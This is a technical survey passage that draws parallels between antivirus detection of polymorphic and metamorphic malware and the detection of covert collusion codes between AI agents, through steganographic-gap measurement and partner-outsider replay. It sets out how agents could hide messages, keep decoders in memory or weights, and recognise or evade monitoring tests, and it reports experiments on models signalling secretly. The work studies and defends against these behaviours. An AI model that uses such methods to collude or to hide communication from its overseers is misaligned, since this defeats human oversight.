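The 1995 patent replaces general rules with a profile of each known virus. Intel processors of the time had 256 basic instruction types, and most mutation engines used far fewer in their decryptors. The Everfire virus's decryptors used eight. As the suspect program runs, the control module checks each instruction and rules out every virus whose decryptors never contain it. Once it has ruled out all of them, either the file is clean or the decryptor has finished and the virus's body, which can use any instruction, has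 started to run. In both cases, the scanner then searches the memory for virus signatures. Scanners had already used this kind of elimination to recognize MtE's decryptors, but here it only determines when to search, and the signatures determine whether the file is infected. The method is weaker against an engine such as DSCE, which used 190 of the 256 types.

The patent includes a test on 18 engines and viruses. For each one, the inventors built a profile from 100 infected files and tested it on another 100, and the scanner detected all of them. Four rival products were tested on 17 of the 18, and the number for which they detected every copy ranged from 5 to 15, depending on the product. The comparison favors the patented scanner, because its profiles came from the same batches of infected files. But it shows how much the stopping rule mattered, since three of the four rivals also used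 emulation.

### Code that starts late or runs slowly

According to Symantec, generic decryption assumes that the virus has encrypted its body, must decrypt it before it can work normally, and takes control as soon as the infected program starts. The last assumption was the easiest to break.

The Positron virus let the infected program run some of its own instructions first. Nachenberg and Haddox explain in *Generic Decryption Scanners* that a control module would encounter ordinary instructions and end the run before reaching the virus. In 1994, another virus, One-Half, scattered its decryptor across the file. Veldman therefore had to revise a rule in ThunderBYTE's control module that any decryption must be over by the time a program jumped to a distant part of the file.

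Letting the emulator run longer doesn't always help. Nachenberg and Haddox imagine an infected program that waits for the user to press a key, where the virus takes control just before the program ends. An emulator has no user, so it could wait forever. Veldman's answer was to have the emulator simulate a key press, though this may not work if the program needs a particular key.

A scanner can also attack weak encryption directly instead of emulating the decryptor. Perriot and Ferrie, both of Symantec, returned to this older method, called x-raying. They pointed out that it also spares the scanner from searching for a decryptor hidden in the middle of a program, which can take a lot of computation.

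Later malware exploited the time limit. By then, researchers were running suspect programs in sandboxes, isolated systems that log a program's actions for a few minutes. In *The Power of Procrastination*, Kolbitsch, Kirda and Kruegel (2011) analyzed a malware sample that began with a pointless loop of 15 million passes. The loop finished in milliseconds on a real machine, but they estimated that it would have taken about ten hours in their sandbox, Anubis, because Anubis logged an operation that the loop kept repeating.

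They responded with an extension called HASTEN. Every five seconds, it uses the program's requests to the operating system to judge whether the program is making progress. If it isn't, HASTEN looks for the loop responsible and reduces the logging there. If that isn't enough, it forces the program out of the loop. Skipping a loop can leave variables with the wrong values, and malware can check for that. HASTEN therefore marks those variables and calculates the correct value on a real processor if the program later needs it.

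Kolbitsch and colleagues ran HASTEN on 29,102 malware samples that were still running after four minutes. It found too little progress in 9,826 of them and identified a loop in 6,237. It brought out new behavior in 1,552, about 5% of the set. Not all of these were stalling on purpose, but 543 repeated one of two harmless requests more than 5,000 times in a loop, which is hard to explain except as deliberate stalling.

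Longer runs in modern sandboxes have brought diminishing returns. *Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) found that most samples ran for either less than two minutes or more than ten, but that 98% of the code they executed had already appeared in the first two minutes. A detector trained on the recorded behavior was also most accurate with a two-minute window. The 98% is a share of the code that ran during the test, so it excludes any code that was waiting for something the sandbox never provided.

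### Code that behaves differently in an emulator

Malware can also check whether it is running on a real machine and do nothing if it isn't. Veldman describes a virus that read the clock twice. The emulator always returned the same time, which showed that the clock was fake, so the virus quit without decrypting itself. Veldman's team changed the emulator to return a different time at each request.

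Most such checks are simple to counter once found, but the malware writer chooses what to check, and the emulator has to match a real machine on all of it. Real machines also differ. A virus called Cryptor relied on a side effect of multiplication that differed between the 80386 and Pentium processors. Many copies made on one crashed on the other, and a scanner that emulated the wrong processor missed them. Nachenberg estimated that covering all the major processor types would take 20 runs per file, which would turn the 25 minutes in the table into more than eight hours. ThunderBYTE avoided this with an emulator that detected when a result depended on the type of processor.

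Chance is harder to deal with. Nachenberg and Haddox describe a virus that reads a constantly changing part of memory and decrypts itself only if it finds a suitable value, perhaps once in ten runs. Such a virus could still spread well. If each emulated run has an independent one-in-ten chance of revealing it, ten runs catch it with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

and it takes 44 runs to reach 99%. They write that an existing virus, Commander Bomber, did something similar by accident, which made reliable detection by emulation impossible. The 1995 patent's scanner had found all 100 of its Commander Bomber test files, so the failures may be too rare to show up in a test of that size.

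Kolbitsch and colleagues summarize three responses from later research to malware that checks for an emulator. The first is to build analysis systems that are harder to tell from ordinary computers. The second is to run the same program with identical inputs in an emulator and on real hardware, since any difference in the results points to such a check. The third is to find the places where a program's next step depends on its surroundings and explore both branches. eSecurity Planet's *When Malware Does Math* recommends two more recent measures: running suspect files directly on real hardware, and speeding up the clock believably so that malware that waits will act sooner.

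### Code with no constant body

Perriot writes in *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* that most people consider emulation the most powerful defense against polymorphism, but that it reaches its limits with metamorphic viruses. An emulator can run such a virus perfectly and still find no constant body to match. Metamorphic viruses can also use the other methods of evasion. Lakhotia, Kapoor and Kumar (2004), in *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*, mention large loops that outlast the scanner's time limit and code that checks for an emulator.

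Even ordinary packed malware can fail to match its signature after the emulator has successfully unpacked it. Stepan notes that some packers cut pieces out of the original program and replace them with equivalent code elsewhere, so the unpacked program differs from the one researchers took the signature from. Researchers can choose signatures that avoid the altered pieces, or write routines that reconstruct the original program.

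### Keys drawn from the surroundings

In all of these cases, the captured file contains the decryption key or the means of finding it. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) shows how to leave the key out. Its agents are ordinary programs that carry encrypted instructions from one computer to another. They compute the key from something they find where they are running, such as a web page, a file or the name of a nearby machine.

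One version works like this. Let H be a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and let N be the thing the program is looking for. The program carries only the value

M = H(H(N)).

The program computes H(H(x)) for each thing x that it observes in its environment. If the result equals M, it has found N, and it uses K = H(N) as the key. An analyst who takes the program apart can read M and see exactly how the test works, but would have to reverse H to get K from M.

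In Riordan and Schneier's first example, which is harmless, an inventor wants to search a patent database for "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without revealing the idea to the database's owner. The search program tests every five-word sequence in the database and decrypts its instructions for reporting back only if it finds that phrase.

An analyst can still guess. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are 20,000⁵, or 3.2 × 10²¹, five-word sequences, and testing a billion a second would take about 100,000 years. The database's owner only needs to test the sequences in the database, which would take a tenth of a second if there were 100 million. The owner will learn what the inventor was looking for, but only if the idea is already in the database.

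The same construction produces what Riordan and Schneier call a directed virus, whose special instructions decrypt only inside one organization's network. Once researchers had a copy, scanners could still detect the rest of the virus by signature, but the researchers would not know what the virus was for. Even an emulator that had unlimited time and imitated the processor perfectly would not help, because the missing key was never in the file. Riordan and Schneier concede that an analyst who has both the program and the right surroundings can learn everything. The defender then has to work out where the program was meant to run and test it there, or in a close enough copy. This may have to happen early, because once a program has found its key, it can discard the test that led to it.

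The private code between the two AI sellers has the same structure, because the convention that gives the message its meaning stays with the recipient. To decode the message, a monitor needs that recipient or a copy that would read it the same way.

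## Replaying a message to its intended recipient

Emulation works on a polymorphic virus because the virus decrypts itself when it runs. The closest counterpart for AI agents is to replay a suspicious message to the agent that received it and watch what that agent does. If the message contains a private code, the recipient can act on it even though the monitor can't read it.

Unlike an emulator, a replay may not expose any decoded text for the monitor to match. The monitor then has only the recipient's behavior to go on, and has to work out how an agent that didn't know the code would have behaved.

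### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues solve this with a second agent. The receiver is the agent that may have the shared secret. The sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't have it. The monitor gives both of them a task with known answers, once with the message and once without, and calculates how much the message helps each:

gain = score with the message − score without it.

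The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain.

Suppose one of the two printer sellers writes that Tuesday's delivery will be late, and the monitor is testing whether this is a code. It asks the receiver and the sentinel to predict whether the writer will hold its price or cut it, which the monitor can check in the sales records. Without any messages, each is right 50% of the time. With messages of this kind, the receiver is right 95% of the time and the sentinel 55%. The gains are 45 and 5 percentage points, so the gap is 40 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalized gap, 40/45 ≈ 0.89. A normalized gap of 0 means the sentinel gains as much from the messages as the receiver does, and 1 means the sentinel gains nothing.

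The receiver may know more about the printer market, which would raise its scores both with and without the message. Subtracting the scores without the message removes much of this effect.

The method needs three conditions:

1. The monitor can intercept the message and give it to both agents.
2. The monitor can observe their responses without letting them do any harm.
3. The message affects the receiver's answers soon enough for the test to record it.

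Anwar and colleagues developed the method mainly for models' written reasoning, which generally meets all three conditions. The second is harder to meet for agents that use tools, because their responses can include payments or changes to files. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem when checking for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent will read. The system reruns one step of the agent's work with the user's request intact or masked and with the retrieved material intact or cleaned. It records the action the agent proposes each time but doesn't carry it out. If the agent still proposes an action when the request is masked but no longer does when the material is cleaned, the material is the likely cause.

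### The coin-flip experiment

Anwar and colleagues tested the gap on codes they had chosen. They trained small models to track a coin through a sequence of flips, rewarding correct answers and penalizing any use of "heads" or "tails" in the reasoning. One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another learned to use those words and also "East" for heads and "West" for tails. They trained a third without a code. The prompts supplied the codewords, so the experiment doesn't show that models would invent them.

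The models then had to answer immediately, with or without reasoning that the four-word model had written. The reasoning raised the four-word model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. It raised that of the model without codewords by only about 4 points, so the normalized gap was 0.92. The two-word model, which knew Sun and Moon but not East and West, gained 37 points as the sentinel, and the gap fell to 0.29. With the four-word model as both receiver and sentinel, the gap was about zero, as expected.

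The gap depends on more than the number of unfamiliar codewords. The two-word model lacked two of the codewords it was reading and had a gap of 0.29. The model without codewords also lacked two when it read the two-word model's reasoning, but there the gap was 0.70. Presumably a reader that has half of a code can work out some of the rest from context. Ordinary models also worked out the codewords more often, and the gap shrank, when the researchers made them think for longer about the Sun-and-Moon reasoning.

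This shows that the measure responds correctly to a known code, but not that it would find an unknown one. The sender and the receiver were also the same model, so the experiment didn't test communication between separate agents.

A poorly matched sentinel can produce a gap even when nobody has hidden anything. Anwar and colleagues give the example of an honest but noisy clue to a yes-or-no question. A receiver that can use the clue is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel too weak to use it is right 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points. In another of their tests, a small sentinel gained more from plain, unencoded reasoning than the larger receiver did, because it started from a lower score. The gap was therefore negative, so a poorly matched sentinel could also mask a real code.

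Even a sentinel of the right size can do badly when the style of the text is unfamiliar. When loan summaries carried a code based on capitals in headings, the sentinel got only 48% of the decisions right, compared with 68% on ordinary summaries. The coded summaries were longer and more hesitant than the ones it had trained on. When the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, so unfamiliar style accounted for about a third of the original 52-point gap. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability, because a gap that remains with the most capable ones is better evidence of a code.

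### Comparing the partner with an outsider

A steganographic gap shows that an agent can use a hidden message, but not that it does so in its own work. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why this difference matters, using simple agents trained to play small games in which they could send each other symbols. In some cases, an agent's symbols carried information about its next move but had no effect on the other player. The paper calls the first property positive signaling. It calls an effect on the other player positive listening, which is necessary for collusion through messages.

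Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, turns this into a test for codes carried by wording. If the speaker has hidden a code in the exact wording of a message, rewording it should change what its partner does. It should make no difference to an uninvolved agent in the partner's position. The test works on records of past runs:

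1. Choose a turn in which the partner read the speaker's message and then acted.
2. Have a paraphraser reword the message without changing its meaning.
3. Give the partner's recorded prompt to a fresh copy of its model several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one, and record the actions it chooses.
4. Do the same with an outsider, which is another copy of the model with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.
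5. Measure how much the rewording changed each agent's actions, and subtract the outsider's figure from the partner's.

Deleting the message would be simpler, but it would remove the meaning along with the wording. Lowe and colleagues also advise against blanking out messages, because the agent then faces an unfamiliar situation.

The measure of change in the last step is the total variation distance. If an agent takes action a with probability p(a) after the original message and q(a) after the reworded one, the distance is

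TV(p, q) = ½ × the sum of |p(a) − q(a)| over all actions.

It is 0 if the agent behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if it never takes the same action in both. Suppose the printer sellers have agreed that a message starting with S means "hold the price". One of them writes "Supplies should arrive on Tuesday", and the paraphraser turns this into "The supplies are due on Tuesday". The replays give these results:

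| Action | Partner, original | Partner, reworded | Outsider, original | Outsider, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the price | 80% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Cut the price | 15% | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Raise the price | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The partner's distance is ½ × (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.05) = 0.40. The outsider's is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.05. The difference of 0.35 suggests that the partner is responding to something in the wording that the outsider can't use.

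Some of this distance could be chance. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), which replays games between AI players with the wording changed, reports that its model can answer the same prompt differently even on the setting meant to minimize randomness. It therefore also replays each game unchanged. Denamganaï collects five replies to each version of a message, so one different reply can change the distance by 0.2. To correct for chance, the test collects a second set of five replies to the original message and subtracts the distance between the two sets of replies to the original.

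### Results from simulated auctions

Denamganaï tried the test in simulated auctions with three sellers and three buyers, all running the same DeepSeek model. Each auction lasted ten simulated hours, and each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. One seller, the speaker, sent short scripted remarks about the market. In the auctions with a code, another seller, the partner, had a private instruction to hold its asking price if the speaker's remark began with S and lower it if the remark began with L.

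There were five kinds of market, with ten auctions of each. In the first, nobody colluded. In the other four, the speaker and partner shared a reward for their combined profit. In one of these, the speaker sent neutral messages. In another, it openly stated what it would do, and in a third, its messages carried the code. In the last, the speaker used the code and also stated an intention, which sometimes matched the code and sometimes contradicted it. The table lists these two cases separately, although both come from the same ten auctions.

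| Market | Partner minus outsider (95% interval) | Auctions flagged from the speaker's messages | Auctions flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
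| Code, with a stated intention that agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated intention that conflicts | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The difference between how much rewording changed the partner's actions and how much it changed the outsider's was large whenever there was a code and near zero otherwise. This difference came from changes in the partner's actions. In the first analysis of the auctions with only a code, rewording changed the partner's actions by 0.62 and the outsider's by 0.00.

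The last two columns show the results for a monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, that read only the messages. When it read only the speaker's messages, it answered "no" in all 50 auctions. No reader could have detected the code from those messages, because the script produced the same kinds of remarks whether or not the partner had been given a code. When the monitor read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten auctions without collusion, because the unscripted sellers talked openly about minimum prices.

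An outsider that ignored all messages would also score zero, so Denamganaï checked whether the outsider responded to what the messages meant. When the speaker stated its intention openly, the message did affect the outsider's actions, but the effect was only 0.05, with an interval that barely excluded zero. A seller has good reason to distrust a competitor's announcements, so a weak response doesn't show that the outsider failed to understand them.

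The test detects a private channel, not collusion. Sellers with a shared reward and neutral messages scored near zero, although their incentives favored keeping prices up. Two agents that had developed a harmless shorthand might score high, so a monitor would still have to find out what the channel was for.

The code in this experiment was also easy to find. The researcher had given it to the partner, and it depended on a feature that rewording nearly always removes. The partner's notes mentioned the code in all 40 of the turns that Denamganaï first replayed, so anyone with the records needed for the replay could have found it by reading them. Replay would be more useful when the secret isn't written anywhere, or when an agent's notes leave it out, but the experiment tested neither case.

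Cost is another constraint, as it was for emulators. Denamganaï collected 23 replies from each of the two agents, 46 in all, for every message tested. Checking every message this way would cost a company far more than running its agents, so it would have to test a sample or use a cheaper method to choose which messages to replay.

### Where agents keep the decoder

Unlike most viruses, agents don't have to send the decoder with the message. They can keep it in their private context, their memory or the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds). This is the main weakness of the comparison with emulation. Whether a replay is still possible depends on where the decoder is and who wants to run the replay.

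If the decoder is in the private context, such as the partner's instructions, a complete record of the prompt includes it. The monitor doesn't need to understand the instructions or know which part matters. In Denamganaï's experiment, the most common reply to the replayed original prompt matched the recorded action in 84% of turns in one set of auctions and 92% in another, so the copy was a good stand-in for the original agent.

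Replaying a message requires more careful records when the decoder is in the agent's memory. An agent may look up old notes as it works, and those notes may have changed since it read the message. The agents may also have established a convention over many earlier messages, which Denamganaï's test would miss because it rewords only the latest one.

When a model's weights serve as the decoder, the problem is different because an outsider may have them too. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether two instances of a model can communicate secretly without arranging anything in advance. One instance saw two words, learned which was the target, and wrote a description of each. A separate instance read the descriptions and tried to choose the target. They ran each pair twice, making each word the target once, and counted a success only if both choices were correct. Guessing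 would succeed 25% of the time.

The sender had instructions to avoid signals that a naive reader would notice, and a small model rejected the obvious ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 92% of the pairs, Gemini 3 Flash on 64%, and the five other models on between 5% and 39%. Both instances knew they were playing a signaling game, which colluding agents might have to work out for themselves. A stronger inspector might also have caught more signals. Even so, the best model needed no shared secret beyond its training and the rules of the game, so an outsider from that same model could understand such a signal as well as the partner does.

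Shirnin and Kudelya found that models communicated worse with models from other families, so an outsider from another developer might be a better choice. Denamganaï proposes this as a next step. If the gap between the recipient and the outsider grows when the outsider comes from another family, the shared weights probably carry the convention. But a model from another family also differs in ability and habits, which can create a gap even when there is no code. A monitor choosing an outsider has to weigh the risk of missing a code against the risk of a false alarm.

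A model's developer is best placed to replay its agents, because it has the weights and can keep the prompts and memory. A company that runs both agents on a rented model is nearly as well placed, since Denamganaï's test needs only the prompts and access to the same model. But the company has to run the test while that model is still available, and providers can update their models without notice.

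An online marketplace whose sellers bring their own agents usually can't replay them. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a similar case in which competing suppliers' agents bid for contracts. A few of them secretly agree on who will win each round, and every bid looks reasonable. The platform can see messages, actions and timing, but not the weights, internal states or private prompts of other firms' agents.

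The marketplace could rent the model that it believes the sellers use. The rented copy might reproduce a convention that any copy of the model would arrive at, but not one in a seller's private instructions. Training a similar agent from scratch probably won't help either. Schroeder de Witt argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) that agents learning to cooperate can usually settle on many different conventions, and that the one they settle on depends on details such as chance and the starting conditions. Someone who can't repeat the same training generally can't reproduce the same convention.

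A marketplace could also test the real agents by sending them messages that appear to come from their partners. Schroeder de Witt points out that this stops working if the agents authenticate their messages, because the marketplace can no longer pose as a partner. Some of the agents in OpenAI's July incident had already begun authenticating their messages because of forgeries.

### What a replay can miss

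Denamganaï's test can't detect a code carried by meaning, such as the late delivery, because rewording leaves the code intact. Denamganaï proves that the difference is always zero if both listeners respond only to meaning and the paraphraser preserves it perfectly.

The steganographic gap doesn't depend on rewording, so it can catch codes carried by meaning. For Anwar and colleagues' two loan-summary codes of this kind, the receiver got 100% of the decisions right, while the sentinel got 52% and 72%, leaving gaps of 48 and 28 points.

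The drawback of this wider coverage is that the monitor must choose the right task. In one test, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words of worked solutions but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer, because the numbers were enough, but large when the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. They also prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them but does on another task. The message must be useless for every task on the list, so adding tasks can only narrow what colluders can hide. A marketplace operator worried about prices should therefore start with tasks about prices.

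The monitor can choose the right task and still leave out something the receiver needs. Suppose "late" means "hold" if a third shop raised its price that morning and "cut" if it didn't, and the third shop raises its price half the time. A replay that omits the third shop's price leaves the receiver guessing, so the gap is zero. Malware that derives its decryption key from its environment evades emulation in the same way. An agent that browses the web or uses other tools depends on a lot of information that the monitor may not be able to reproduce.

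Colluders may also recognize the test and behave innocently, as some viruses do when they detect an emulator. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can tell records of evaluations from records of real use. Leading models did much better than chance, and four open models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81. A replay of a real prompt with one message reworded should be harder to recognize than an artificial test, because nearly everything in it is genuine. Measuring the steganographic gap is probably easier to spot than a replay, because it requires giving the receiver a new task.

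Anwar and colleagues argue that a receiver would still find it hard to cheat on their test. Ignoring the message completely would look suspicious. To hide its advantage, the receiver would have to do about as well as the sentinel, and the monitor can make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels. This argument is weaker for Denamganaï's test, where a partner that recognizes a replay only has to respond to the plain meaning of the message, as an innocent agent would. Neither paper includes an experiment with colluders that were trying to evade its test.

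Finally, the effect may come too late. If a message on Monday tells a seller to hold its price the following week, a replay that records only the seller's next action will miss the effect. The monitor can run the replay for longer, but small random differences then accumulate as each reply affects the next. Even a replay that reveals the effect helps only if the monitor runs it before the harm is done. Schroeder de Witt notes that the steganographic gap's value as a defense depends on whether the effects of a hidden message become visible in time to prevent the damage.

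## Reducing mutated code to a standard form

The fractions 2/4, 3/6 and 50/100 look different, but reducing them to lowest terms shows that they all equal 1/2. Normalization similarly rewrites different versions of a program into one standard form so that a scanner can compare them. A program is in normal form when none of the normalizer's rules can change it any further.

Ideally, every variant of a virus would have the same normal form, and no other program would share it. One ordinary signature of that form would then detect every copy, even of a metamorphic virus. Most normalization also doesn't require running the program, so the scanner needs no time limit and the virus can't check whether it is in an emulator.

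### Borrowing from compilers

A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and removes work that the program doesn't need. Mutation engines mostly add such work, so in 2003 Perriot proposed using compilers' techniques to remove it from viruses such as Zmist and Simile, before or instead of emulating them.

Here is a harmless example. The program starts at line 3, and only the value of *total* matters afterwards.

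```
1   total = a + 60
2   stop
3   a = 5 × 6
4   b = a − 8
5   go to line 1
```

Three techniques reduce this to a single assignment:

1. **Jump removal** puts the lines in the order in which they run: a = 5 × 6, then b = a − 8, then total = a + 60.
2. **Constant folding** calculates in advance any value that is the same on every run. Here a is always 30, so b is 22 and total is 90.
3. **Dead-code elimination** deletes assignments whose results the program never uses. Nothing uses b, and now that the last line is simply total = 90, nothing uses a either. Only total = 90 remains.

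Another copy might set c to 100 and then calculate total = c − 10. It would reduce to the same line, so one signature would match both copies.

To find dead code, the normalizer works backward from the end of the program. A variable is live at some point if the program may still use its current value. For each instruction,

live before = (live after − variables it sets) ∪ variables it uses,

where ∪ combines two sets. At the end of the example, only total is live. If the last line is total = a + 60, then a is live just before it, and the normalizer has to keep a = 5 × 6. Once constant folding has changed the line to total = 90, nothing is live before it, and both earlier assignments can go. One technique often creates work for another in this way. Symantec's *Countering polymorphic malicious computer code through code optimization*, a patent that Perriot's employer filed in 2004, therefore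 repeats the steps until a round changes nothing or the scanner reaches a set number of rounds.

The patent describes samples of several viruses. For Zperm, removing the jumps was enough to make a simple search string work. Zmist built its data through arithmetic, and constant folding uncovered the text "with morning comes Mistfall", which a scanner could search for. Dislex's decryption loop shrank from more than 30 instructions to six, which would make emulating it about five times faster. These are single examples, and the patent gives no detection rates.

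Simplifying machine code is riskier than simplifying the toy program. Deleting a pair of instructions that seem to cancel out can change what a program does if the program later reads the memory they used. Symantec accepts some such errors because a scanner usually only has to recognize the simplified code, not run it. The amount of dead code is also a clue, since it typically makes up more than 25% of a polymorphic engine's output and almost none of an ordinary program, although some legitimate packed programs also contain a lot of it.

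In 2006 Bruschi, Martignoni and Monga, in *Using Code Normalization for Fighting Self-Mutating Malware*, measured how much this kind of cleaning helps. They collected 114 copies of the decryptor of Simile, which they call by its other name, MetaPHOR. They described each copy by seven counts, such as its numbers of jumps and calls, and calculated its distance from the original:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between the counts).

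Normalization raised the number of copies with exactly the same counts as the original from 29 (25%) to 85 (75%), and shortened the code by about 57%. Accepting any distance below 2 would raise recall to 91%, but four of about 1,000 functions from harmless programs would then match too, a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.4% per function. A large program can have thousands of functions. Normalization took between 0.2 and 8 seconds per function, and the researchers found it extremely slow on whole programs.

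### Undoing reordering, junk and packing

*Malware normalization* (Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues, 2005) describes a normalizer that undoes three common ways of disguising code, then passes the cleaned-up program to an existing antivirus product.

To undo reordering, the normalizer looks for instructions that the program can reach only by a jump. One of the jumps to each such instruction is unnecessary, so the normalizer replaces that jump with the instruction itself. To remove junk, it tests whether a stretch of code leaves every variable unchanged. It first checks for known patterns, then runs the code on random values, which can prove that the code isn't junk but not that it is. It uses logical proof tools for the harder cases. If they can't determine whether the code is junk, the normalizer leaves it in.

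The normalizer doesn't have to run a program unless the program is packed. It runs packed programs in an emulator, stops as soon as a program begins to execute code it has written to memory, and saves the unpacked code as a new program.

Removing junk doesn't always bring back the original code. Suppose a virus adds 1 to a number and its engine disguises this as +1 −1 +2 −1. Deleting the first two steps leaves +2 −1, while deleting the last three, which also cancel out, leaves +1. Both results are correct, so the normalizer needs a fixed rule for choosing between them, and it deletes the longest stretch it can. Researchers have to take their signatures from normalized samples, because the normal form may differ from the virus they captured.

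The first test used 3,000 reordered copies of the Beagle.Y virus. Sophos's scanner detected none of the copies with 90% of their code affected by reordering, but it detected all of them after normalization. In *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection*, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues then tested 712 reordered and 570 junk-filled copies of ten viruses, along with 90 packed copies of Netsky and Beagle viruses. The table shows detection rates before and after normalization. For reordering and junk, it covers only the most heavily altered copies.

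| Scanner | Reordered | Junk added | Packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 40.7% → 100% | 25% → 100% | 57.8% → 94.4% |
| Sophos | 10% → 100% | 7.5% → 100% | 58.9% → 83.3% |
| Norton | 67% → 100% | 69% → 100% | 60.0% → 75.6% |
| ClamAV | 75.5% → 100% | 76.5% → 100% | 28.9% → 82.2% |

Norton and ClamAV started with higher detection rates because some of their signatures matched the viruses' data, which reordering and junk code don't change. Some packed copies still escaped detection because the scanners' signatures depended on where the program started, and the packers had changed the starting point. ClamAV also lacked signatures for some of the unpacked viruses.

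The perfect scores came from variants that the researchers made themselves, using the same disguises the normalizer was built to undo, so the scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers also didn't test clean programs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The normalizer took about 10 to 20 seconds per file to undo either reordering or packing, and much longer to remove junk. Even at 10 seconds per file, a disk with 10,000 programs would take 28 hours, compared with 25 minutes for an emulator with the 1995 patent's limit. Some of the rebuilding also needed manual work.

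### Reversing a virus's own rules

A general-purpose normalizer isn't guaranteed to reduce all variants of a virus to the same form. *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting* (Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues, 2006) shows how to guarantee this for some viruses by starting from the virus's own mutation engine. Each engine it considers has a finite list of rules that replace a few instructions with an equivalent sequence or insert junk. An analyst can extract these rules and reverse them.

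Term rewriting is the theory of such replacement rules. A set of rules gives every program exactly one normal form if it has two properties:

- **Termination** means that no series of replacements can go on forever. Walenstein and colleagues ensured this by pointing every rule toward the shorter code or, if the lengths were equal, toward the code that came first in a fixed alphabetical order.
- **Confluence** means that the order of the replacements doesn't affect the final result. If a program x can turn into either y or z, further replacements can always turn both into the same program w.

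A virus whose own rules had both properties would eventually reach a form that it could no longer change.

Simply reversing a virus's rules often fails to give confluence. Let L stand for loading a number into a register, S for saving the register's contents, and D for saving the number directly. Suppose a virus can replace D with LS and can add a useless L after any S. The reversed rules are

LS → D and SL → S,

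and each applies only if the program doesn't use the register's contents afterwards. Now take the sequence LSL. Using the first rule turns it into DL, and neither rule can change that. Using the second rule first gives LS, which the first rule turns into D. The sequence therefore has two normal forms. Adding a third rule, DL → D, makes both routes end at D.

Knuth-Bendix completion is the standard way to find such conflicts and add the missing rules. It may never finish, and no method can complete every set of rules. If it finishes, and the conditions attached to the rules are correct, all variants of the virus share one normal form that no other program has.

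Walenstein and colleagues tried this on Evol, which they estimated could produce at least 10⁶⁸⁶ different copies in a single generation. They extracted 55 rules from it by hand, and all but five overlapped with other rules. They then normalized 26 variants from six generations without completing the rules. The table gives the averages.

| Generation | Instructions before | Instructions after | Lines not shared with the original's normal form | Seconds |
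|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,182 | 2,167 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3,257 | 2,167 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4,524 | 2,177 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 5,788 | 2,183 | 16 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 6,974 | 2,191 | 24 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 8,455 | 2,204 | 37 | 11.2 |

Even in the sixth generation, more than 98% of the normalized code matched the original's. When the researchers added the missing rules by hand, all 26 variants reduced to the same 2,166 lines.

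Neither version checked the conditions on the rules, which would have been slow and sometimes impossible. Instead, both tried the unconditional rules first. In the letter example, ignoring the conditions could turn SLS into SS, and the second S would then save the wrong number. The researchers found such mistakes at two places in the code with the incomplete rules and at three with the completed ones. They thought a user was very unlikely to have a harmless program close enough to Evol for these mistakes to matter, but they didn't test any harmless programs.

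This method can't find a virus whose engine nobody has analyzed. Signatures can't find new viruses either. Walenstein and colleagues expected the extra work of analyzing engines to be manageable because new engines were rare and virus writers often reused old ones.

### Comparing the shape of programs

Small differences can survive normalization, and a virus like Zmist also scatters its code through the program it infects. Bruschi, Martignoni and Monga (2006), in *Detecting Self-Mutating Malware Using Control-Flow Graph Matching*, dealt with both problems by comparing the normalized programs' control-flow graphs. Each graph has a node for each stretch of code that always runs straight through, and an arrow for each way the program can move from one stretch to another. They labeled each node with the kinds of instructions it contained, such as integer arithmetic or comparison. A scanner looks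 for the virus's graph inside the graph of the suspect program. The pieces of the virus can be anywhere in the file, as long as the normalizer has found the connections between them.

Finding one graph inside another can take impractically long in the worst case. But a program's graph has few arrows for its size, and the slowest search took under six seconds on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Loading the largest graphs took more than three minutes.

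Bruschi and colleagues write that about 115 normalized copies of Simile all had the same shape. That seems overstated, because in the experiment they cite, only 85 of 114 copies matched the original exactly. Most of the remaining differences came from stray bytes after the decryptor that the experiment's tool had mistaken for instructions.

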